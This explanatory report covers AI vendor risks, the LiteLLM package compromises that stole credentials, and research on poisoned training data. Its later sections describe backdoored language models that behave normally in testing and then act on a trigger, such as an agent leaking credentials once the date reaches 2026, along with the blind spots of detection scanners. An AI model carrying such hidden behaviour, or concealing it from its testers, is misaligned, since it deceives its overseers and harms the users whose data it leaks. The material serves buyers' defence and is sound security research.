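# Telling apart compromise, foreign-control, continuity and procurement risks in AI vendors

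## Four kinds of AI vendor risk and how to tell them apart

AI vendor risk is the chance that an organisation comes to harm through a company that supplies it with artificial intelligence. Few organisations train their own AI models. Most buy access to a model, the trained program that turns a request into text, code or a decision, or buy a product that contains another company's model. Banks, hospitals and ministries that rely on these purchases for daily work are exposed to the supplier's security, legal position, reliability and commercial choices. Risk managers often call all of this "supply chain risk", which in general use means any risk that arises through a supplier. Two US procurement statutes define the phrase more narrowly, and their definitions differ.

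The harm comes in four kinds, with different causes and mostly different remedies.

*Technical compromise* is unwanted functionality or access that the vendor, an insider or an outside attacker has hidden in a product. For example, a coding model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour activated by a trigger) might write safe programs until a request contains a particular phrase, then write unsafe ones.

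*Foreign-control risk* is the risk that another government can make a vendor hand over data, change a product or stop serving a customer, by law or informal pressure. For example, a security service might order a chatbot company in its own country to hand over the conversations of a customer abroad.

*Continuity risk* is the risk that a service stops or degrades for any reason, accidental or deliberate. For example, a bad update might take a model offline for a day, so that doctors who dictate their notes to it have to type them instead.

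*Procurement risk* is the risk that a contract or purchasing decision changes the price, permitted uses, access or eligibility to buy. For example, a vendor could rewrite its usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do with a model, so that it forbids an insurer's fraud checks.

Procurement risk is probably the least familiar of the four to security staff, because it involves no failure or attack. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build a search system from fully open models, lists pricing, terms of service, permitted uses and continued access as things an outside provider can change. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service narrow what an armed force can decide to do. That term covers both procurement and continuity risks.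 The buyer can also cause the change. For example, head office may remove a supplier from the approved list, so a branch loses a tool that still worked.

### Why one score misleads

If a buyer rates vendors from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each of the four risks and averages the marks, very different vendors can get the same score. A vendor with a 2 on every risk averages 2, and so does one with a 5 for foreign control and a 1 for each of the others. The first needs routine precautions, but the second may be unusable for anything confidential, however good its uptime. Using the worst mark instead of the average would flag the second vendor, but the buyer still wouldn't know from the score which risk to address.

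A control that reduces one risk can also increase another. A second supplier keeps work going when the main one fails, but it also receives the buyer's data and runs its code inside the buyer's network. A right to refuse updates lets the buyer avoid unwelcome changes to a model, but using it leaves known security holes open for longer. Buying only from domestic firms lowers foreign-control risk, but it may leave the buyer with two suppliers that rent the same data centre, so one outage could stop both.

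Other controls do one job well but do not reduce the remaining risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that AI service contracts include a ban on training models with the customer's data, audit rights, approval of any subcontractor who processes that data, and notice of a breach within the customer's legal deadline, which is 72 hours under the EU's data protection law. A buyer with these clauses will learn of an intrusion sooner, but the clauses will not prevent it and cannot override a government's order to the vendor.

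### Five questions

The answers below describe the typical case of each risk.

| Question | Technical compromise | Foreign control | Continuity | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | The vendor, an insider or an outside attacker | A government with power over the vendor | Anyone or nobody: an attacker, a bankrupt owner, a bad update, a flood | The vendor or the buyer, through a contract or purchasing decision |
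| Does it depend on secrecy or bad intent? | Yes: a buyer who knew would remove it | No: the power often rests on published law, though an order may be secret | No | No: the change normally arrives in writing |
| Could it happen if the vendor behaves honestly? | Yes, unless the vendor planted it | Yes: an honest vendor obeys the law | Yes | Yes |
| What evidence would reveal it? | Code review, file fingerprints, behaviour tests, network logs | Ownership records, the law where the vendor and its servers sit | Outage history, a map of shared suppliers, a failover drill | The contract, the usage policy, renewal notices, approved-supplier lists |
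| Which control reduces it? | Integrity checks, testing, limits on what the product can reach | Choice of jurisdiction, sending less data, running the model in-house | A second supplier on separate infrastructure, a rehearsed exit plan | Price caps, notice periods, agreed uses, a credible alternative |

An honest vendor will not build a backdoor into its product, but it can still ship a component that an attacker altered, comply with a court order, suffer a power cut or double its prices. Reference checks and assurances of good character therefore address only a few of these risks.

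Evidence about one kind of risk also can't be used to assess another. A buyer learns nothing from a clean code review about who can give the vendor orders, and a vendor with a spotless uptime record can still change its usage policy next month.

For the bottom row, many buyers start from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US standards institute's catalogue of safeguards. One useful but narrow control has the buyer verify software with one-way hashes that the developer provides. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The buyer recomputes the hash after delivery, and a mismatch reveals tampering along the way. A match shows only that the buyer has the file the vendor released, so the check can't detect tampering that happened before release.

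The other safeguard gives the customer sole control of the encryption keys for material it stores on or sends through an outside system, so the outside company's staff cannot read it. This works well for archives. However, an ordinary hosted model has to process the readable text of a request to answer it, so the text is exposed on the host's computers during processing, even if the customer holds the keys to the archive. NIST also offers the option of confining processing and storage to US territory, which lowers foreign-control risk for an American agency but would raise it for a European buyer.

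### When one event is two kinds

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order came in a letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company disabled both models for all customers that day. Its other models remained available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

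Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that everyone lost access to the models because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. Businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), the administration let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, with access due to return the next day.

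The type of risk depends on where the customer is as well as on what happened. For a German manufacturer, this was both foreign control and a continuity failure, because another country's government used its power over the vendor and a service stopped. A manufacturer in Ohio would class it only as a continuity failure, since the government was its own.

Judged by the five questions, the event looks nothing like a compromise. A government letter caused the shutdown, the vendor announced it the same day and concealed nothing, and no inspection of the product could have predicted it. A rehearsed exit plan (a tested procedure for moving to another supplier or working without one) would have helped both the German and the American. The German also has to decide whether a second American supplier is enough. It would have covered this order, which named two models from one company, but would not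 cover an order against American models in general. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. The weights of such a model, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, can be downloaded and run without the developer's servers. They add that this reserve is more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

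### Three ways of buying AI

How much power a vendor or a government has over a buyer's AI depends heavily on whose computers run it. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) breaks an AI system into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and separates the roles companies play in each. For models, the roles are creator, host and user. This distinction is useful here because the power to see data and to switch a model off belongs mostly to the host, while the power to shape the model's behaviour begins with the creator.

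When the vendor hosts the model it created, requests travel over a network to computers that the vendor runs or rents. The vendor can technically read those requests, even if it has promised not to, and can replace the model with a new version. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on the resilience of firms that depend on AI, notes that a firm can watch for drift, a gradual change in a model's performance, when it hosts the model or can observe it closely, but that this is much harder when the firm reaches the model through an interface whose version may change without notice. The vendor can also switch the service off for one customer or all of them, as can anyone with power over the vendor or the data centre it rents.

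A cloud company can instead host models from several developers on its own machines and sign the contract with the buyer. The cloud company handles the requests, and whether the developer can also see them depends on the arrangement between the two companies. A buyer should get the answer in writing. The developer produces new versions and usually has a say in when old ones are retired, while the cloud company decides which models it offers and where. Either company may be able to end access. A buyer who already trusts its cloud provider gets a familiar contract and security settings, but more companies can interrupt the service.

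With self-hosting, the buyer runs the model on computers it controls, generally after downloading open weights. Requests stay on the buyer's systems unless the surrounding software sends them out. The model stays the same until the buyer replaces it, and no vendor can turn it off remotely, but behaviour learned in training remains in the weights. Continuity becomes the buyer's job, so its engineers have to find processors, patch the software and handle outages at any hour. If a "self-hosted" model runs on leased cloud servers, the cloud company can still turn it off, though the developer can't.

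### How existing guidance groups the risks

US agencies review suppliers under control SR-6, "Supplier Assessments and Reviews", in the NIST catalogue. It requires an organisation to assess the supply-chain risks of each supplier, and of what the supplier provides, at an interval the organisation chooses. According to NIST's explanatory note, the review covers the supplier's processes for security and supply-chain risk, foreign ownership, control or influence, and the supplier's ability to assess its own suppliers. Reviewers may draw on intelligence and public sources, and may look for signs of stolen information, poor quality control or counterfeits. NIST's summary of the latest release, from August 2025, lists changes to other controls but not to SR-6.

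SR-6 puts compromise and foreign control into one review, and its text does not mention outages or contract changes. Separate entries in the catalogue address continuity. They call for a diverse set of suppliers and for an adequate supply of critical components through multiple sources, stockpiled spares or interchangeable parts. This advice has hardware in mind and fits hosted models poorly, because customers cannot stockpile them. The closest equivalent to a spare is a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

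The federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a US entity as under FOCI when a foreign interest has enough power over how the entity is run that classified information could reach people with no right to see it, or that work on a contract involving such information could suffer. The foreign interest must hold that power, directly or indirectly, through shares, contracts, board appointments or similar means. The power counts even if the foreign interest is not using it.

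That last provision is the most useful part for an AI buyer because it tests for capacity, so the buyer need not wait for misconduct. The rest of the regulation fits AI buyers less well. Its remedies include independent board members, less foreign income, physical separation of the sensitive unit, and the transfer of voting rights to US citizens with security clearances, which all suit an American contractor with a foreign investor. But a developer based in Hangzhou or Paris is not a US entity, and most buyers hold no classified information. A change in voting rights also would not have protected Anthropic's European customers in June 2026, when the pressure came from the vendor's home government. That pressure still counts as foreign-control risk, which, as defined above, covers any government foreign to the buyer.

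The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US health organisations, has published a more recent and much more detailed document for health care, the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). It follows a purchase through seven phases, from deciding whether AI is needed to retiring the system. The vendor evaluation phase covers the vendor's financial stability and business continuity, the country where data is held, standard contract terms, protection against data poisoning (planting material in training data to change a model's behaviour), dependence on other companies' models, and promised uptime. This phase has no separate item for foreign control; the closest is data location. The results go into a "Vendor Scorecard with risk rating" and a recommendation to approve, approve with conditions or reject.

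The guide does recognize the differences between the risks. The same phase produces a list of unmet requirements, which can preserve the detail that a rating loses, and the contract phase separates the remedies quite well. There the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends terms on pricing and permitted uses, advance notice of updates (for example, 30 days for routine ones and 72 hours for security patches), a right to delay or reject them, at least 12 to 18 months' warning before a product retires, and help with moving to a replacement. The risks are merged at the point of decision, when a committee sees the rating.

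*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of risks around the credentials that AI systems use, combines risks in a different way. Its heading for foreign states covers both the use of poisoned data or compromised model weights to sway a company's decisions and the use of regulatory power. A buyer finds poisoned data by testing the model but finds regulatory power by reading the law, and fixing one problem does not reduce the other, even though the same government may well be behind both.

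### A bank with three suppliers

Corrib Bank, a fictional mid-sized Irish lender, uses AI from three sources. Its customer-service staff draft replies with an American company's model, which the bank accesses through an American cloud platform. Its credit department summarises loan files with a Chinese open-weight model, which the bank downloaded last year and runs on its own servers in Galway. Its compliance team sorts money-laundering alerts with a tool from a Dublin start-up. The start-up has no model of its own and resells one from another company, which the contract does not name.

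The bank's supplier register has a single column for risk. All three entries read "medium".

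## The LiteLLM compromise: malicious code in a trusted AI component

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package, maintained by a company of the same name, that lets a program send requests to more than 100 AI models through one interface. Developers use it to switch between models without rewriting their software, so a machine that runs it often holds access keys for several model providers. On 24 March 2026 attackers released two versions of the package that stole those keys, along with most other passwords on the machine. The attack was a technical compromise by outsiders, and the supplier was one of the victims.

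### How the attackers gained the power to publish

The attack began with the compromise of Trivy, an open-source security scanner that developers run on their own software to look for known weaknesses. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates that compromise to 19 March and traces the same campaign through several other developer tools before and after LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) attributes the LiteLLM attack to the group TeamPCP.

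LiteLLM's automated build system ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses in this setup. The system did not fix which version of Trivy it used, so it could pick up an altered one. Every step of the build shared one environment, which let the scanner read secrets meant for the publishing step. Those secrets were long-lived and included the credentials for PyPI, the public index from which Python users download packages. The two executives believe the attackers obtained these credentials through the altered scanner.

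The attackers then uploaded packages directly to PyPI, version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a buyer who reviewed it would not have found the malicious code. FutureSearch, the AI research company that first reported the attack to PyPI, notes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that version 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source code.

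### What the code took, and for how long

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway, a server that handles model requests for a whole organisation. Version 1.82.8 added a second file that ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch, the code gathered cloud credentials, database passwords, remote-login keys, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets, then encrypted them and sent them to a web domain that imitated LiteLLM's. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed together, the code also tried to read the cluster's secrets and install a lasting backdoor on each server.

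FutureSearch found all this because the attackers made a mistake. A plugin in an engineer's code editor depended on LiteLLM and fetched the new version. The second file then kept launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Sources disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads, and Snyk gives about three hours. PyPI's figure is probably the best, since PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. In its timeline, the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is inconsistent with a 40-minute window. The maintainers told anyone who had installed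 or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems, and defenders should use that wider range.

### Which organisations reported harm

Downloads can outnumber victims, because one company's build system may fetch the same package many times a day. The blog post *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK reconstructed a list of victims from stolen material that the attackers had left in public. The list, which CloudSEK published on 11 August, covered more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines, the automated servers that assemble and test software. Being on the list indicates that an organisation was exposed, but doesn't establish that anyone used the stolen keys.

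Few organisations have described actual damage. Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to help train AI models for companies including OpenAI, was the first to confirm a breach, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). It called itself one of thousands of affected firms (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). The breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion group called Lapsus$ released what it said was a sample of stolen data, including internal chat messages, but it is unclear how the group's data relates to the LiteLLM attack (SC Media, *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). FutureSearch reported minimal damage to itself and no leak of user data.

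### Why checks on the supplier would have passed it

If a buyer had vetted LiteLLM thoroughly on 23 March, an ownership search would have found nothing relevant, because the attackers held no shares or board seat. The company's nationality was also irrelevant, since no government had given it an order. Its uptime record could have been perfect, and PyPI delivered the malicious versions as promptly as the good ones. A contract review would have found no change in price or permitted uses. A security questionnaire might even have misled the buyer, because LiteLLM could have truthfully answered that it scanned its software for weaknesses, although the attackers got in through the scanner.

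Many victims would not have vetted LiteLLM, because another product included it. Hnyk counted 2,337 packages that depended on it. The compliance tool that the fictional Corrib Bank buys from a Dublin start-up could contain one of them without the bank knowing.

### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, and attackers breached the new one seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to 27 May, when a file in one of the company's public repositories exposed the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff spotted the error, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

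On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave control of all the company's repositories, and the attacker used it to steal tokens from two engineers with maintainer privileges. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that same week to ship fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

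Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on PyPI and in LiteLLM's registries of container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs. PyPI froze its copy at 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the container images by 14:20. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

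### Where each control would have acted

The first chance to stop the March attack came inside LiteLLM's build system, before the attackers had published anything. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature gives the publishing job a token that soon expires, so the developer has no permanent password for a rogue scanner to find. PyPI says that LiteLLM adopted the feature after the attack, and it was in place in October. Short-lived credentials don't help once an attacker controls the release process, because the system will then issue new ones to the attacker. Buyers can't require an open-source project to use Trusted Publishers, but they can also limit the value of stolen credentials on their own machines. If a server's only key opens one model service, up to a spending limit, a thief gets far less from it than from an administrator's password.

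Release signing is the next control, applied between upload and installation. The developer signs each release with a secret key, and the buyer's installer checks the signature against the matching public key. In March the attackers had LiteLLM's PyPI credentials. If LiteLLM had been signing its packages with a key kept somewhere else, the attackers could not have produced a valid signature, and an installer set to reject unsigned packages would have refused both versions. LiteLLM only began signing its container images with version 1.83.0, after the attack. Signing did not stop the malware in October, when LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" it. By mid-November the company had switched to keyless signing, which relies on the identity of the build process instead of a stored key. There is then no signing key to steal, but a hijacked build process can still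 sign releases. A signature also can't reveal behaviour hidden in a model's weights.

A buyer has the most direct control when downloading a component. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every component, so a build keeps using those versions until someone deliberately changes the file. Users of LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March compromise because the image fixed its versions this way. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. By Hnyk's count, 88 per cent of the dependent packages allowed the malicious versions.

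Staying on a fixed version can leave security flaws unpatched, however. A cautious buyer might have stayed for months on version 1.82.6, the last clean release before the attack. That would have avoided the malware, but LiteLLM later disclosed an ordinary vulnerability in how its gateway checks access keys, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6.

Delaying upgrades is a middle course between the two. PyPI describes settings that make an installer ignore any package less than, say, three days old. Both LiteLLM attacks ended within hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. The method depends on somebody else finding the malware first, and in March that discovery depended on a bug that crashed a laptop. The wait would not stop malicious code that goes unnoticed for a week. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which PyPI recommends pairing with a scanner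 for known vulnerabilities.

Even if the malicious code ran, limits on outgoing traffic could have kept the stolen keys from leaving. A server allowed to contact only approved addresses could not have reached the attackers' domain. A list of known bad addresses would have missed the domain because it was new, and a person skimming the logs could easily have mistaken it for the LiteLLM domain it imitated. An approved list is practical on a production server that talks to four model providers. It is much harder to use on a developer's laptop, which needs most of the internet, and FutureSearch found the malware on such a machine. Filtering outgoing traffic also does not stop code from spreading between servers inside the network.

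A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and their versions, was useful after the first warning, though it would not have prevented the March compromise. Every buyer had to find out whether LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 was anywhere in its systems. Companies with an up-to-date list for each product could search for those versions quickly, while others had to go through their build logs, using scripts that LiteLLM published if they wished. Because a bill of materials covers only what went into a finished product, it misses a plugin on an engineer's laptop and may miss a temporary build machine that fetched the bad version and no longer exists. It also doesn't show which passwords an affected machine held.

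Replacing those passwords comes last, because new credentials don't remove a backdoor, and an attacker who still has one can steal them too. They also don't recover data that has already been taken. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. Speed matters because attackers use stolen credentials quickly. Martin reports from Wiz's findings that, after the October release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models they could reach. The replacement also has to be complete. LiteLLM replaced its credentials after March, but it exposed a new key in May and failed to cancel it, which was enough to allow the October compromise.

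### A breach of a vendor's records

An intruder can also get into an AI vendor's systems without altering anything the vendor sells. For example, an intruder might enter the vendor's business systems through another company's software and copy customers' contact and account details, but never reach the model or the release system.

In March, a LiteLLM customer had hostile code running on its own machines. The customer in the example instead faces the possibility that a stranger knows its account details, which might lead to convincing fraudulent emails, but the model it uses is unchanged. It needs prompt notice of the breach, a warning to staff about such emails and perhaps a new contact address. Lock files and outgoing filters would not help it, and a notice clause would have been too slow to help a LiteLLM user whose keys were stolen within minutes.

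A data breach can lead to tampering. LiteLLM's October attack started when an intruder read secrets in an internal tool. For eleven days no customer received anything malicious, but one of those secrets gave control over what the company released, and the breach became tampering. A customer who hears of a breach at an AI vendor should ask what the intruder could change as well as what they saw, and whether the vendor has replaced every credential that could give access to its release system. If the vendor can't answer, the customer has reason to hold off on updates until it can.

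## Poisoned training data: hidden behaviour inside a model

The malicious LiteLLM packages contained code that an engineer could open and study, but a model can hide unwanted behaviour without any such code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a language model consists of weights and the code that turns them into answers, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malware in the code, or in the files that store the weights, is a familiar problem, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. Data poisoning changes what the model learns without altering the code.

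Reviewers can't read a model's weights the way they read code, because weights are numbers, not instructions. A programmer who wants software to malfunction once 2026 begins has to write a line that checks the date, and a reviewer can find that line. Training can teach a model the same rule by slightly adjusting millions of weights that also affect its harmless answers.

### How a trigger separates testing from use

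*SilentCall* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent, a model that acts through other software, by training it further on a small set of paired conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 system date and an extra action that sent login credentials to an outsider. The resulting agent took the extra action only when the date was in 2026. A buyer who tested it in December 2025 would have seen it behave normally, but it would have started leaking credentials on 1 January without any update.

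More testing helps little if no test contains the trigger. A typical model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. An attacker could therefore choose any of 125 trillion three-token phrases as the trigger. Behaviour that changes with the prompt doesn't prove sabotage, however. Researchers have found that a DeepSeek model writes less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, which could be a side effect of ordinary training.

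### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from websites where anyone can post. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of that text or a certain number of documents. If the share matters, large models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

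The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

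They planted a harmless behaviour, in which the model would write gibberish after a particular string of characters (the trigger). Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because it can be measured straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that produces insecure code usually needs further training before it can be measured reliably.

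To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger. They scored the output by perplexity, which is higher when the next token is harder to predict, so random text scores very high. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

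The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the models grew, so their share of the training text shrank. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters times 20 tokens per parameter), of which 0.0035 per cent were poisoned. The largest trained on 260 billion, of which 0.00016 per cent were poisoned, or roughly one token in 620,000.

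Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more directly to buyers because many of them fine-tune models or pay someone to do it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the full dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

The pretraining result has important limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a commercial model, and gibberish is a simple behaviour that a user would notice at once. Anthropic says earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass a model's safety rules. Anthropic also thinks attackers find it harder to get documents into a developer's training data than to write enough of them. The experiment did not show that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into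 a product.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors the researchers had deliberately put into models. Later results have been mixed.

Souly and colleagues tried to train away the German-switching behaviour by showing the poisoned models German questions with English answers. At least 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and a larger set brought it almost to zero in an open model. However, the researchers knew what they had planted and picked examples to counter it, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't do on purpose. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a clean round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two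 answers, switched off a backdoor planted in fine-tuning.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much worse result. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1 per cent of the text, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary phrase that could appear in a user's request, the backdoor worked on 13 per cent of test requests in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), 52 per cent in the middle one and 93 per cent in the largest (4 billion). A request counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced it, and they scored the same as clean models on capability tests.

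This attack used about half a million poisoned documents, far more than 250. The team also tried 2,500 shorter documents, with about as much text in total as the 250 in the earlier experiment. In a single training run with these documents and a rarer trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4 per cent of requests. So the figure of 250 does not apply to backdoors that do real damage, at least at these model sizes. The rise with model size is more worrying, because commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters and nobody has published the same test on one.

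### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner first gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings, which often contain pieces of the poisoned data. It then picks out fragments that recur and tests each as a possible trigger, looking for three signs: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes unusually predictable, and the answer differs sharply from the normal one. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and measures how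 much the answers change.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

Microsoft's method works best when both the trigger and the response are fixed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's first step on a model whose trigger was a conversation showing an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues had a similar problem in 2025 when they tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, and succeeded only with toy backdoors.

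Hughes, Xing and colleagues built the largest set of test cases, about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for *ToxScreen* (2026). Their most successful method tried each of about 24,000 candidate words in some 150 prompts and ranked the words by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings, but that result overstates the method's success because the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list. In one model, 97 per cent of random candidates also produced the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's first place was meaningless. Three methods that searched for a trigger without such a list never found it.

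Two papers from November 2026 instead start from a comparison. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracts the original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and looks for tokens that the change affects unusually strongly. Because every fine-tune changes some of the same things, the method also needs a few clean fine-tunes as a baseline. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. An early version flagged two of six clean models whose training settings differed from the reference set, and a correction removed both false alarms.

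*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) considers a buyer who receives a model update from a supplier. A script turns the change in weights into a one-page summary. Another language model compares the summary with a short statement of what the update is supposed to do, and flags any other change that affects security. This model flagged 40 of 47 updates containing the study's main backdoor, which redirected web requests to a different address, and 7 of 320 clean updates. It flagged none of the 48 backdoored updates that came as adapters, which are small add-ons that many suppliers use because they are cheaper to train.

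A simpler check did as well or better. Bulut ran the old and new models on six example tasks and listed the tokens the update made more likely. With that list, the reviewing model flagged 46 of the 47 updates and 41 of the 48 adapters. None of these checks used the trigger, but the backdoor apparently left traces in the model's ordinary predictions.

False alarms can make a scanner useless. In an early test reported in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner flagged all three backdoored models, but also all five clean ones.

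### Which buyers can use these methods

Most of the methods need the model files, which a customer of a hosted service doesn't have. For such customers, *ConfGuard* (2025) proposes a check that runs while the model is in use and needs only the probability of each token in the answer, which some hosted services report.

| Method | What the tester needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues: scan for memorised triggers | The model files | Anyone who downloads the model |
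| Hughes and colleagues: ranked candidate words | The weights, a known behaviour to look for and a list of candidates | A downloader with a specific worry and a large computing budget |
| Khilar: compare weights | The suspect weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tunes | A buyer of a fine-tuned open model who has specialist staff |
| Bulut: summary of an update's weights | Old and new weights, plus clean fine-tunes for reference | A self-hosting buyer with specialist staff |
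| Bulut: compare outputs | Both versions, with access to token probabilities | Most self-hosting buyers |
| *ConfGuard*: watch answers in use | The probability of each output token | Customers of hosted services that report it |

Corrib Bank could run Microsoft's scanner on the Chinese model in Galway this week. It can't scan the American model behind its customer-service replies, but it can ask the developer whether anyone has scanned it, which method they used and which version they tested. Before checking the Dublin start-up's tool, the bank has to find out whose model the tool uses.

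### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that one supplier update in 1,000 contains the kind of backdoor that Bulut mainly studied. Among 100,000 updates, 100 would be bad, and the weight check would miss about 15 of them while passing about 97,700 clean ones. An update that passes therefore has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of containing the backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000. The check would also flag around 2,200 clean updates along with 85 bad ones, so a flagged update should be investigated before anyone accuses the supplier.

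That improvement holds only for backdoors the check is good at finding. Bulut also planted a backdoor that changed a single character in a web address, and the weight check found it in none of 12 updates. Passing the check would not lower the buyer's risk from that backdoor. Buyers don't know which kind an attacker would choose, so they can't calculate how much a clean result has lowered their risk.

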